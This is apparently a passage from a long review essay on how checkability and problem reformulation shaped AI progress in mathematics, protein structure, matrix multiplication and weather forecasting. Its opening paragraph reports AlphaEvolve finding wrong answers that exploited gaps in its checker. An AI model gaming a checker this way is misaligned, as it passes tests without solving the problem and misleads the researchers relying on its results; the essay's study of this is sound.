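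The 1% figure also depends on wrong candidates arriving more or less at random. A search keeps whatever scores well, so it tends to collect wrong candidates that the checker scores highly. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". For instance, when a condition had to hold at every point on a line but the checker tested only some points, AlphaEvolve would find answers that exploited the gaps. In the matrix work, Novikov and colleagues closed one gap by rounding every number to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring, so that an approximate answer could not pass as an exact one. *The Verification Horizon* argues more generally that every checker is a proxy for what people want, and that optimising against it widens the difference between the two.

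### Making checks cheap in advance

A field can do some of the checking work beforehand. Wei's simplest example is an answer key. Once somebody has worked out the answer, anyone can check any number of attempts with almost no effort. Test suites do the same for software, since reading code for errors is tedious but running a thousand prepared tests is quick. The tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for.

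Formal proof is the strongest form of checking, though it requires mathematicians to restate their problem in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. It can also cover infinitely many cases, which testing can't. Georgiev and colleagues wanted small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces built from prime numbers. The scoring program could test a recipe for these sets on many primes, but the recipe had to work for infinitely many. In three dimensions, another DeepMind system found a proof for one recipe, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

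Using a language model as the checker may not be a safe way to skip the preparation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, across a range of tasks, models' accuracy as checkers rose and fell with their accuracy as solvers, so they were weakest as checkers on the tasks where people would most like help.

It is easy to underestimate the work of preparing a check. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours at most, on average, to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the same system spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and scores that led to valid answers. The two findings are compatible, because a first version of a checker takes hours and a good one may take much longer. Outside mathematics, the decisive check may take longer than the project has. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and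 colleagues (2026) describe turning 20 practical problems into tasks with hidden checkers. They give the example of scoring designs for engineered viruses that deliver gene therapies by their measured fitness in experiments, because the benefit to patients takes too long to observe.

### Claims that are easier to state than to check

Some claims are easy to make but slow to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. If a trial took five years, a researcher could finish six in a thirty-year career. An AI that proposed a million diets overnight would do little to advance nutrition science, which already had plenty of diets to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites thalidomide as a case where this gap caused serious harm, because chemists could make the drug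 well before biologists could check its long-term side effects.

Other checks are slow because they depend on context. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) examines the case of fundamental physics. Physicists infer a Higgs boson from a statistically significant departure from what existing theory predicts, and whether an error matters depends on where in that inference it falls. If a program catches 60% of the collisions of interest instead of 80%, physicists who account for its efficiency only need to collect more data. But a program that generates fake background data with the wrong distribution can lead to a false discovery.

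Physicists can test a method on simulated data, where they know the right answer, but the simulation may be wrong about exactly the unfamiliar phenomena they hope to find. If an AI agent tunes an analysis on real data instead, it will adapt to chance fluctuations in them, and the data can no longer serve as an independent test. Grosso and colleagues therefore want agents to tune their analyses only on simulations, with the real data kept for the final test. A proof checker, by contrast, remains just as reliable after checking the same theorem a billion times. Grosso and colleagues write that physics has nothing equivalent, and that checking an agent's complicated analysis can be as hard as writing it by hand.

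### Is it really a law?

Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. His evidence shows that easy checking and rapid progress go together, but not how much slower progress is without easy checking.

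Factoring is the standard counterexample to the idea that easy checking makes a problem easy. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Wei's list of properties explains why: factoring lacks a continuous reward, because a wrong factor, like a wrong code for the safe, gives no sign of how close it was. Wei could also reply that his law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but that makes the law hard to refute, since anyone can call a task impossible after failing at it. His bolder prediction, that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years, is easier to test because it has a deadline.

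*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that being able to check answers does not produce good candidates to check. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of small set, it did poorly until they told it how small a set was known to be possible. It then quickly found sets close to that size. The hint changed the model's proposals but not the checking. The group concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve did best where the answer needed a new combination of standard ideas, and was probably the wrong tool where it needed a deep new idea. The mathematical results of 2026 came from much stronger models, which suggests that progress depends on the model proposing answers as well as on the checking.

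*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* raises a sharper objection. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. On this view, people believe checking is easy because they tend to choose problems where it is. One reply is that users don't have to judge every possible program, since they can demand a proof that the program stops and reject anything too obscure to follow. This works well where such proofs exist, but less well where the checker has to rely on its own judgement and the search in effect selects for candidates that fool it.

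Success on tasks that are hard to check is also some evidence against the law. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI researchers whose model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad say they trained it on hard-to-verify tasks without formal proof tools. But a written proof is hard to check only in the sense that it takes an expert some time. As one of the team said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, people agree about whether a proof is correct far more readily than about a poem. The task had objectively correct answers but no quick way to check them, so the result counts against a strict reading of the law much more than against a loose one.

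Karpathy has loosened his position too. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports a later talk in which Karpathy said that a model's abilities also depend on what AI labs happen to put into its training. His example was the jump in chess skill between two generations of OpenAI's models. Dubach also reports that Karpathy now expects AI to automate nearly everything eventually, and that verifiability mainly determines what comes first. On that reading, a field whose checks are slow and expensive will be automated later, but it can speed this up by building better checks.

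## How are scientific problems rewritten so that a machine can learn them?

Besides developing better checks, a field can make its problems ripe sooner by reformulating them, which means changing what the model receives, what it must produce, or which score it is trained to improve. Chemists did this on a small scale when they stopped asking whether a compound dissolves and instead predicted its solubility as a number on a logarithmic scale. The four cases below changed the problem much more, and each new version left out something that scientists had wanted from the old one.

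### Matrix multiplication becomes a game

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance when they run neural networks. Suppose A has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and B has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product C has the rows

(ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh),

so the schoolbook method uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

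- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of C is then m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅, and the bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches 1×5 + 2×7.

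According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Strassen's formulas replace one multiplication with 14 extra additions. This saves work on large matrices because the letters in the formulas can stand for whole blocks of numbers. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, a computer can split each into four blocks, apply the formulas, and repeat this inside every block, for ten levels in total. It then does 7^10 multiplications, about 280 million, instead of 8^10, about 1.1 billion.

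For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's formulas twice takes 49 multiplications, and for half a century nobody did better. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for better methods into a game for one player and trained a DeepMind program, AlphaTensor, to play it. For 2 × 2 matrices the game works like this:

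1. The board is a tensor, here a 4 × 4 × 4 block of numbers. Its three directions stand for the four entries of A, the four of B and the four of C. A cell holds 1 if the schoolbook method adds that product to that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1.
2. For each move, the player chooses a combination of entries of A, a combination of entries of B, and the entries of C that receive their product. This describes one multiplication. The program subtracts the effect of that multiplication, which mathematicians call a rank-one tensor, from the board.
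3. Each move costs one point, and the player wins when every cell is 0.

The moves of a finished game add up to a correct method for multiplying matrices, and the points lost equal the number of multiplications it uses. For two 2×2 matrices, playing the schoolbook method clears a single 1 from the tensor with each move and loses eight points, while playing Strassen's formulas loses seven.

Strassen's first product shows why the game is hard. It subtracts 1 from eight cells, changing two from 1 to 0 and six from 0 to −1. The board now has 12 non-zero cells instead of 8, even though six more moves will clear it. A player who judged positions by counting non-zero cells would avoid this move. AlphaTensor therefore had to learn to recognize which positions are nearly solved, as AlphaGo did, and for most matrix sizes of interest it had more than 10^12 moves to choose from at each step.

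The program also needed solved examples. Finding the moves that clear a given board is very hard, but building a board from given moves takes only arithmetic, so Fawzi and colleagues added up the effects of random moves to make 5 million boards with known solutions. These boards do not resemble the real ones much, yet training on both kinds together worked far better than training on either alone. The team also restated each matrix problem in about 100,000 random coordinate systems. The program needed to solve only one of these versions, because a solution in any of them converts exactly into an ordinary multiplication method.

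AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it found more than 14,000 new methods that use 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve reduced the count to 48 for complex numbers, and the method in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) does the same with fractions. According to *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026), 48 is still the best known count in any number system that allows halving, and 47 is possible so far only in systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists a 47-multiplication method for complex numbers as an open problem and notes that few people believe 48 is the minimum. Minimums are known only for smaller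 matrices. The minimum is 7 for 2 × 2 matrices, and *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) shows that it is 23 for 3 × 3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2.

### What the matrix game leaves out

AlphaTensor could build its moves only from a fixed list of coefficients, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Fawzi and colleagues warned that this limit might cause it to miss good methods. They were probably right, since the methods that multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications use complex numbers or halves, which aren't on the list.

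A score that counts only multiplications also ignores additions and rounding errors. The first 48-multiplication method for fractions needed 315 additions and scalings, which Dumas and colleagues cut to 204. With the best constants they list for each method, the 48-multiplication approach takes about 5.67·n^2.7925 operations on large n × n matrices, and a refined version of Strassen's takes about 5·n^2.8074. If one ignores the smaller terms, the newer method needs fewer operations only once n passes roughly 4,500. The variant in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) has smaller rounding errors but uses more additions.

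Researchers can sometimes revise a score to include something it left out. Fawzi and colleagues kept the same game but gave AlphaTensor a bonus for methods that ran quickly on a particular chip. It found methods that ran faster than Strassen's despite using more additions, because the chip's software could merge the additions efficiently. Methods tuned to one chip did worse on another.

The game also covers only one matrix size at a time, but mathematicians usually want a method that works for every size. In a related problem, multiplying a special kind of n × n matrix by a vector, AlphaTensor solved the cases from n = 3 to n = 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in its answers and proved that it works for any n, using (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications where earlier methods needed about n². For n = 10, that is 54 multiplications instead of about 100.

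### Protein structure changes form three times

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it folds into a particular shape. Biologists used "the protein folding problem" for at least two questions: how the chain folds, and what shape it ends up with.

A simulation can show both how a protein folds and what shape it ends up in. The computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats. Each step can cover only about two femtoseconds, or two million-billionths of a second, so a protein that folds in a millisecond needs about 500 billion steps. By 2011, D. E. Shaw Research had folded a dozen small, fast-folding proteins this way on a supercomputer built for the purpose. A model could not easily learn the folding process from data, because experiments rarely record atoms in motion. The roughly 150,000 structures that biologists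 had collected show only finished shapes, so they are data only for predicting the final shape.

Learning became practical when researchers concentrated on that question and broke the shape into small pieces. Many species carry versions of the same protein. Suppose amino acid 20 has a positive charge and touches amino acid 75, which has a negative one. A mutation that flips the first charge would push the two apart, so it tends to survive only alongside a mutation that flips the other. If the two positions keep changing together across species, they are probably in contact. The model could therefore take a family of related sequences as input and predict whether each pair of positions is in contact, usually defined as closer than 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

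Rewriting the problem in terms of pairs of amino acids provides many more training examples. A protein with 200 amino acids has one shape but 19,900 pairs, so 150,000 structures of that size would supply about 3 billion labelled pairs, although pairs in the same protein are far from independent. Using pairs also allows partial credit for a partly correct answer.

Predicting only whether two amino acids are in contact treats a pair 9 ångströms apart like a pair 50 ångströms apart. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, instead assigned each pair a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms. A separate procedure then bent a model of the protein chain until its distances fitted the predictions as well as possible.

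Building the shape in a separate procedure was a weakness. Predicted distances can contradict each other. For example, if A is 4 ångströms from B and B is 4 ångströms from C, A cannot be 12 ångströms from C. Training scored only the table of distances, so it did not correct the network for errors that appeared when the procedure built the shape.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 closed this gap by predicting the positions of the atoms itself. It was trained "end to end", meaning that the errors between its predictions and the laboratory structure were used to adjust the entire network, including the part that processes the related sequences. A protein has no natural up or down, so a score that compared raw coordinates would penalize a perfect prediction that happened to face another way. DeepMind therefore designed a score that measures, relative to the position and orientation of each amino acid in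 turn, how far the other atoms lie from where they should be. The team kept the table of distances as an additional training target.

None of the learned forms describes how a protein reaches its shape. In the conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis calls AlphaFold 2's output a "static snapshot" and says that biologists also need to know how proteins interact and change shape. AlphaFold 3 partly meets this need by predicting how pairs of molecules fit together. Hassabis also suggests minimising free energy, which is at a minimum when a molecule is stable, as the sort of objective a natural system offers. AlphaFold 2 was instead trained to match laboratory structures, because biologists had many of them. It also relies on related sequences, so its accuracy falls sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

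### Weather becomes a step repeated many times

Forecasting centres divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of fluid flow in small steps of time. The learned models keep the steps and replace the equations. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, describe the form that the leading models share. If Y(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, the model learns a function f such that

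Y(t + 1) ≈ f(Y(t)),

and then applies f to its own output to look further ahead. DeepMind's GraphCast uses the last two states instead of one. Its steps are six hours long, so a ten-day forecast applies the model 40 times.

In this form, historical records need no separate labelling, because each recorded state is the correct answer for the state before it. GraphCast trained on 39 years of records at four states a day, or about 57,000 examples. Each state describes six quantities at 37 heights and five more at single levels, which is 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe. The records come from a reanalysis, in which a forecasting centre combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps. The learned model therefore depends a good deal on physics-based modelling, the method it competes with.

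Repeated steps also compound errors. If each step increased the error by 5%, it would be about seven times as large after 40 steps. DeepMind reduced the problem by training GraphCast on chains of up to 12 of its own steps. Olivetti and Messori point out that nobody has shown that forecasting step by step always beats a model trained to jump directly to a chosen day. They add that one group did better with a chain of models, each tuned to a different part of the forecast period.

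The score causes a further loss. Most of these models learn to minimise the average squared error. Suppose the rainfall Y at some place is uncertain and the model forecasts a single value c. Then

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)².

The model cannot change the first term, so it does best by setting c to the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If there is a 90% chance of no rain and a 10% chance of 100 millimetres, the best forecast is 10 millimetres, even though that is not one of the possible outcomes. The same averaging across a whole map produces the blurry storms described earlier. Forecasts further ahead are blurrier because later weather is more uncertain, so the average covers more possibilities.

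Some models minimise the average absolute error instead, which is worse for this example. The best forecast under that score is the median outcome, so the model would predict no rain at all. Both scores also penalise overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, while Olivetti and Messori note that underestimating the rain in a flash flood does far more harm than predicting rain on a dry day.

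Models also have few examples of rare events to learn from. Two of the models that Olivetti and Messori reviewed did reasonably well on extreme weather in limited tests but consistently underestimated how extreme it would be. Some leading models at the time did not forecast total rainfall or peak gusts. In 2024, DeepMind changed the output again with GenCast, which generates one plausible future at a time. Forecasters run it repeatedly to see how much the futures differ. A single run does not have to average over possibilities, so it can produce sharply defined storms.

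### Proof becomes text that a program accepts

Mathematicians normally write proofs for each other and leave readers to fill in steps that seem obvious, but Lean, the proof checker described earlier, does not fill in missing steps. To use it, somebody must first write the theorem in Lean's language. Proving the theorem then resembles a game in which Lean displays the goal, the player writes a line, and Lean either rejects the line or displays what remains to be proved.

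For example, suppose the player must prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The player knows that the numbers are 2k and 2m, and must find a whole number that gives their sum when doubled. The player offers k + m. Lean then shows a smaller goal, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which the player proves with a line that calls a standard algebra routine. No goals remain, so the theorem is proved, and no expert has to check the proof.

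DeepMind built AlphaProof on this form, using the methods of its game-playing programs. It mainly lacked theorems to practise on, because mathematicians had written few in Lean. DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them.

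An inaccurate translation matters much more when someone wants a particular question answered. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 as 5. A mathematician who forgets this may get a valid proof of a theorem they didn't intend. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches the intended question.

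A proof that OpenAI released in November 2026 illustrates a milder gap. It gives 9/4 as the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power ω such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω operations when n is very large. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compares the written theorem with the version in Lean. The Lean version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply. The written theorem also allows division, and it states that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n. The difference matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't lower it over infinite number systems. But readers who need the minimum for a particular matrix size have to rely on the written argument.

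The formal version also leaves out why anyone would want the theorem. Lean accepts a proof whether the fact it proves is dull or important. Hassabis told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science", and that coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem.

### Moves that recur

In the protein and weather cases, researchers fitted the question to existing records. Biologists had deposited finished protein shapes, and forecasting centres had reconstructed decades of past weather, so the models learned to predict finished shapes and the next six hours of weather. This kind of reformulation takes the least work, but relying on a convenient archive can lead a field away from its original question. For instance, AlphaFold was less useful to people who wanted to know how proteins misfold than to people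 who wanted to know what shape a drug must fit.

Where no archive of examples existed, researchers made their own. AlphaTensor's team started from answers and built the questions they solve, while AlphaProof's team translated existing problems in bulk. Building questions from answers works when it is much easier than the reverse, and the same imbalance makes answers easy to check. The method can mislead when the manufactured questions differ too much from the real ones, so AlphaTensor's team trained on the real target at the same time.

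Researchers also reduced what a model had to learn from data by using their knowledge of which changes leave a problem the same. A rotated protein is the same protein, so AlphaFold 2's training score is not affected by rotation. A matrix problem in new coordinates is the same problem, so AlphaTensor's team rewrote problems this way to make more training examples.

The four forms differ most in how reliably the model's answer can be turned into an answer to the original question. A cleared board converts into a multiplication method that is certain to work, and a proof accepted by Lean is certain to prove its formal statement. A predicted protein shape or a forecast has no such guarantee, so scientists must compare it with an experiment or wait to see the weather. Judging such predictions also requires a record of the model's past performance, which may be a poor guide for unusual proteins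 or unprecedented storms.

### Can anyone tell beforehand that a good form exists?

Experts have guessed wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and found the method with seven only after that attempt failed.

The history of ω is a more striking example. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371 with increasingly elaborate methods. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI lowered it to 9/4 by restating the problem in terms of multiplying polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2x + x²). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the argument. It assigns each tensor a value, roughly the amount of matrix multiplication that can be extracted from it, which cannot exceed the amount of computation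 the tensor requires. It then proves a rule for adding up the values of pieces that overlap in one of their three directions.

They first apply the rule to a tensor that Strassen studied in 1987. For any whole number n, its cost is n + 1 and its value is at least (2n)^(ω/3), so

n + 1 ≥ (2n)^(ω/3).

Setting n = 3 gives ω ≤ 3·log 4 / log 6, or about 2.321. These few lines beat the result of decades of work, and apart from the new rule, their ingredients were old. Polynomials do better still. Multiplying two polynomials with a terms each costs about 2a − 1 multiplications, and the same reasoning gives

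a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω).

This holds for arbitrarily large a only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4. A year earlier, nobody in the field had good reason to expect polynomials to be the right place to look.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a particular form of a problem can yield no further improvement. According to Doğan and colleagues, another group showed that its rules for combining polynomial tensors cannot give anything below 9/4. OpenAI's November proof went further and ruled out improvement by any method. Such proofs are rare outside mathematics. A biologist, for example, has no comparable way to show that no better description of a cell exists.

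Before researchers commit years to a proposed form of a problem, they can check with little effort whether the new input contains enough information to determine the output. In the 1960s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unravelled an enzyme and watched it regain its working shape by itself, which was good evidence that a protein's sequence determines its structure, at least for some proteins. Meteorologists knew from the equations of motion that the present state of the atmosphere largely determines the next. This check can rule out a hopeless form, but passing it doesn't show that a machine can learn the problem. The safe with its 20-digit code would pass, because the lock determines the code.

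Another check is to try the rewritten problem on cases with known answers. AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's seven-multiplication method for 2 × 2 matrices and the best known method for 3 × 3 matrices, which showed that the game could lead to good methods before anyone relied on it for larger sizes.

A form can also fail such a trial and later prove good. In the early 1990s, biologists proposed reading contacts from paired mutations, but for years the predictions were poor. Too few related sequences were available, and the statistics could not distinguish direct contacts from indirect links, as when positions 1 and 3 vary together because both touch position 2. Around 2010, cheaper sequencing and better statistics greatly reduced both problems.

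This weakens the three-part test as a way of ruling problems out. A problem passes Hassabis's test if somebody can convert it into a suitable form, and nobody can check every possible conversion, so a verdict of "unripe" applies only to the forms people have thought of so far. An AI can also find a new form itself, as it did with the polynomial route to 9/4, although people had already posed that question precisely. Hassabis said that current systems lack the creativity to ask the right question.

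## What did experts expect before deep learning succeeded in protein structure and weather?

Experts' forecasts are easiest to judge when they wrote them down before the outcome was known. Around 2020, several groups of weather specialists discussed in print, in unusual detail, whether neural networks could replace the physics-based models that forecasting centres run. Most thought this would not happen soon. Protein scientists left fewer written forecasts, but the contest they have run since 1994 shows how good their methods were at each date.

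### Why weather specialists doubted

Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, at a supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany, expressed the best-known doubt in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021). They thought physics-based weather models might one day become obsolete, but that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first.

They had a demanding target in mind. A forecasting centre works in stages. It merges millions of scattered observations into a complete estimate of the atmosphere's present state, a step called data assimilation. It then runs a physics-based model forward from that state and corrects the output. Schultz and colleagues asked whether neural networks could replace all of this, from raw measurements to finished forecast. They gave several reasons for caution:

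- Extreme events are rare. At any one place in Germany, more than 25 millimetres of rain in an hour occurs fewer than ten times in a decade, so a network has very few examples to learn from.
- A network can learn false relationships, and nothing forces it to conserve mass or energy. They expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the design.
- Forecasting centres run their models many times from slightly different starting states to see how much the outcomes differ. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble, and neural networks had nothing comparable.
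- Observations have gaps and errors, and weather varies on scales from minutes to years.
- The field had few benchmark data sets on which machine learning researchers could compete. They named one exception, WeatherBench, which came out in 2020.

They also distrusted some of the good results already published, and were right to, even though neural networks later succeeded. The temperature at 3 p.m. is usually close to the temperature at 2 p.m., so if researchers assign hours at random to training and testing, the test set is full of near copies of the training set. Schultz and colleagues found several studies that had made this mistake and drawn overly optimistic conclusions.

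Some of the people building the networks were doubtful too. Rasp and Thuerey's 2020 paper, *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, compared its network, which had the best WeatherBench results at the time, with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely considered the best in the world. One standard measure is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. In three-day forecasts, the network's typical error in this height was about 27 metres, compared with 16 for ECMWF's model. In five-day forecasts, the errors were about 51 and 34 metres.

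Rasp and Thuerey then tested whether a bigger network would close the gap. Each time they doubled the network's width, the error fell by less than before and the network overfitted more, meaning that it did worse on new weather than on the weather it had trained on. They inferred that the amount of training data probably limits forecast skill. Adding 150 years of simulated weather from a climate model helped, but the simulations were too coarse for detailed forecasts. They concluded that a purely data-driven approach was unlikely to close the gap because "not enough training data exists".

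This was a reasonable reading of a small experiment, in which each network took about a day to train on a single graphics card. Rasp and Thuerey knew the trend might not hold, and cited recent work in which very large networks started improving again after a period of overfitting.

ECMWF was also cautious in the ten-year roadmap for machine learning it published in January 2021. It expected to use machine learning throughout its existing system by 2031, for tasks such as correcting errors and speeding up parts of the physics-based model. A neural network that makes the whole forecast appeared only in an appendix, in a list of about two dozen research projects. The roadmap set no scientific milestones, because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs".

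In a 2020 workshop talk, Peter Dueben of ECMWF presented the full replacement of conventional models with machine learning as one possible future and called the range of uncertainty "still very large". *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of summer-school slides from the same year, included the opposite possibility, that machine learning would have no long-term effect at all.

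### What the optimists had to go on

The optimists included Dale Durran of the University of Washington and Jonathan Weyn, who had moved from there to Microsoft. In an October 2021 talk, *Can Deep Learning Replace Current Numerical Weather Prediction Models?*, they and their colleagues argued that deep learning could change forecasting as much as computers had in the 1950s. Their main evidence was an ensemble of 320 forecasts. Each described the atmosphere with six maps on a grid of about 150 kilometres, whereas ECMWF's ensemble used 91 vertical levels and a grid of 18 kilometres for the first 15 days.

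The small network was nearly as skilful as ECMWF's ensemble five to six weeks ahead, though no forecast has much skill at that range. Over the first two weeks, where accuracy matters most to forecasters, it was well behind. But it could produce a one-week forecast in a tenth of a second, which made very large ensembles practical, and these give better estimates of the chance of extreme weather.

In a second talk, *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*, Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to expect small networks to do well. A physics-based model needs a fine grid partly to solve its equations accurately. If its grid points are less than 15 kilometres apart, its vertical layers need to be thinner than 200 metres. But nobody can predict the atmosphere in that much detail for long, so a good forecast may need far fewer numbers than a good solution of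 the equations. They also ran their network for 195 simulated days without physical constraints, and its weather maps were still realistic enough that Durran invited the audience to pick out the simulated one.

### What happened next

The first strong result was already out by the time of that second talk. According to ECMWF's retrospective *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* (2025), in February 2022, one year after Schultz and colleagues' paper, the independent researcher Ryan Keisler posted a model that beat the main US physics-based model. Olivetti and Messori count at least seven groups that claimed, from early 2022 to early 2024, to have beaten ECMWF's main single forecast on key variables.

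The Chinese company Huawei posted Pangu-Weather in November 2022 and published it the following year in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*. It consists of four networks that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A five-day forecast takes five 24-hour steps instead of 20 six-hour steps, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Five days ahead, its error in the 500-hectopascal height was about 30 metres, compared with 34 for ECMWF's forecast. Rasp and Thuerey's network had an error of 51 metres two years earlier, though on a much coarser grid. For 88 tropical cyclones in 2018, Pangu-Weather misplaced the eye by an average of 120 kilometres three days ahead, compared with 162 for ECMWF's forecast.

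DeepMind's GraphCast followed a month later. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's most detailed forecast, on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time up to ten days ahead. ECMWF's retrospective gives the figure as more than 99%, which matches DeepMind's result for the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where most weather happens. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere.

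ECMWF had reasons to be suspicious. Most of the newcomers came from outside meteorology. The blurring described earlier could inflate their test scores, and so could starting the models from a reanalysis, which includes observations that would arrive too late for a live forecast. In early 2023, ECMWF began running the models live from its own starting data. Both effects accounted for some of the models' advantage, but the models remained significantly better.

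ECMWF built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and put it into daily operation in February 2025. It beats the physics-based system on the vast majority of scores. ECMWF's 2021 roadmap had set a goal of using machine learning to speed up at least two parts of the conventional model by 2025.

An ensemble version of AIFS followed in July 2025. It deals with blurring by training on a different score, the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast under this score is a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. If X and X′ are two independent draws from that range and y is what happens, the score is

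CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|,

and lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Take the earlier example of a place with a 90% chance of no rain and a 10% chance of 100 millimetres. A forecast of 10 millimetres, the average, scores 18 in expectation. A forecast of no rain scores 10. A forecast that gives both outcomes their true probabilities scores 9, which is the best possible. The network therefore no longer gains by hedging towards the average.

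Other centres have followed. In December 2025, the US agency NOAA put its own learned global models into operation, including one adapted from GraphCast. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes an international project to compare learned, physics-based and hybrid models. Once trained, a learned model makes a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on one graphics processor, while ECMWF's physics-based model needs about half an hour on some 50 supercomputer nodes. ECMWF estimates that the learned model uses roughly 1,000 times less energy. It expects learned models to become the default for most purposes. It also expects physics-based models to continue alongside them, because they offer more forecast products and can serve as a backup in unprecedented conditions, such as after a major volcanic eruption.

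### Which doubts about weather held up

Record-breaking weather is the most contested case. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models beat learned ones on record-breaking extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains why other groups had reached the opposite conclusion. HRES, a physics-based model, predicts record-breaking events much more often than the learned models, which are trained to predict an average or middle outcome. HRES therefore scores better when researchers count only occasions when an extreme event occurred. The learned models usually score better on measures that penalise false alarms more than misses.

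Scoring forecasts only on extreme events is misleading. If records fall on 10 days out of 1,000, a forecaster who predicts a record every day is right on all 10 record days and wrong on the other 990. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma, and Schultz and colleagues warned about it in 2021.

A fairer comparison measures how much a user could learn from each forecast, because a user can correct a consistent error, such as predicting 60 millimetres of rain whenever 100 fall. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes a method that converts each model's single forecast into probabilities before scoring it. Under this method, GraphCast and FuXi, another learned model, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

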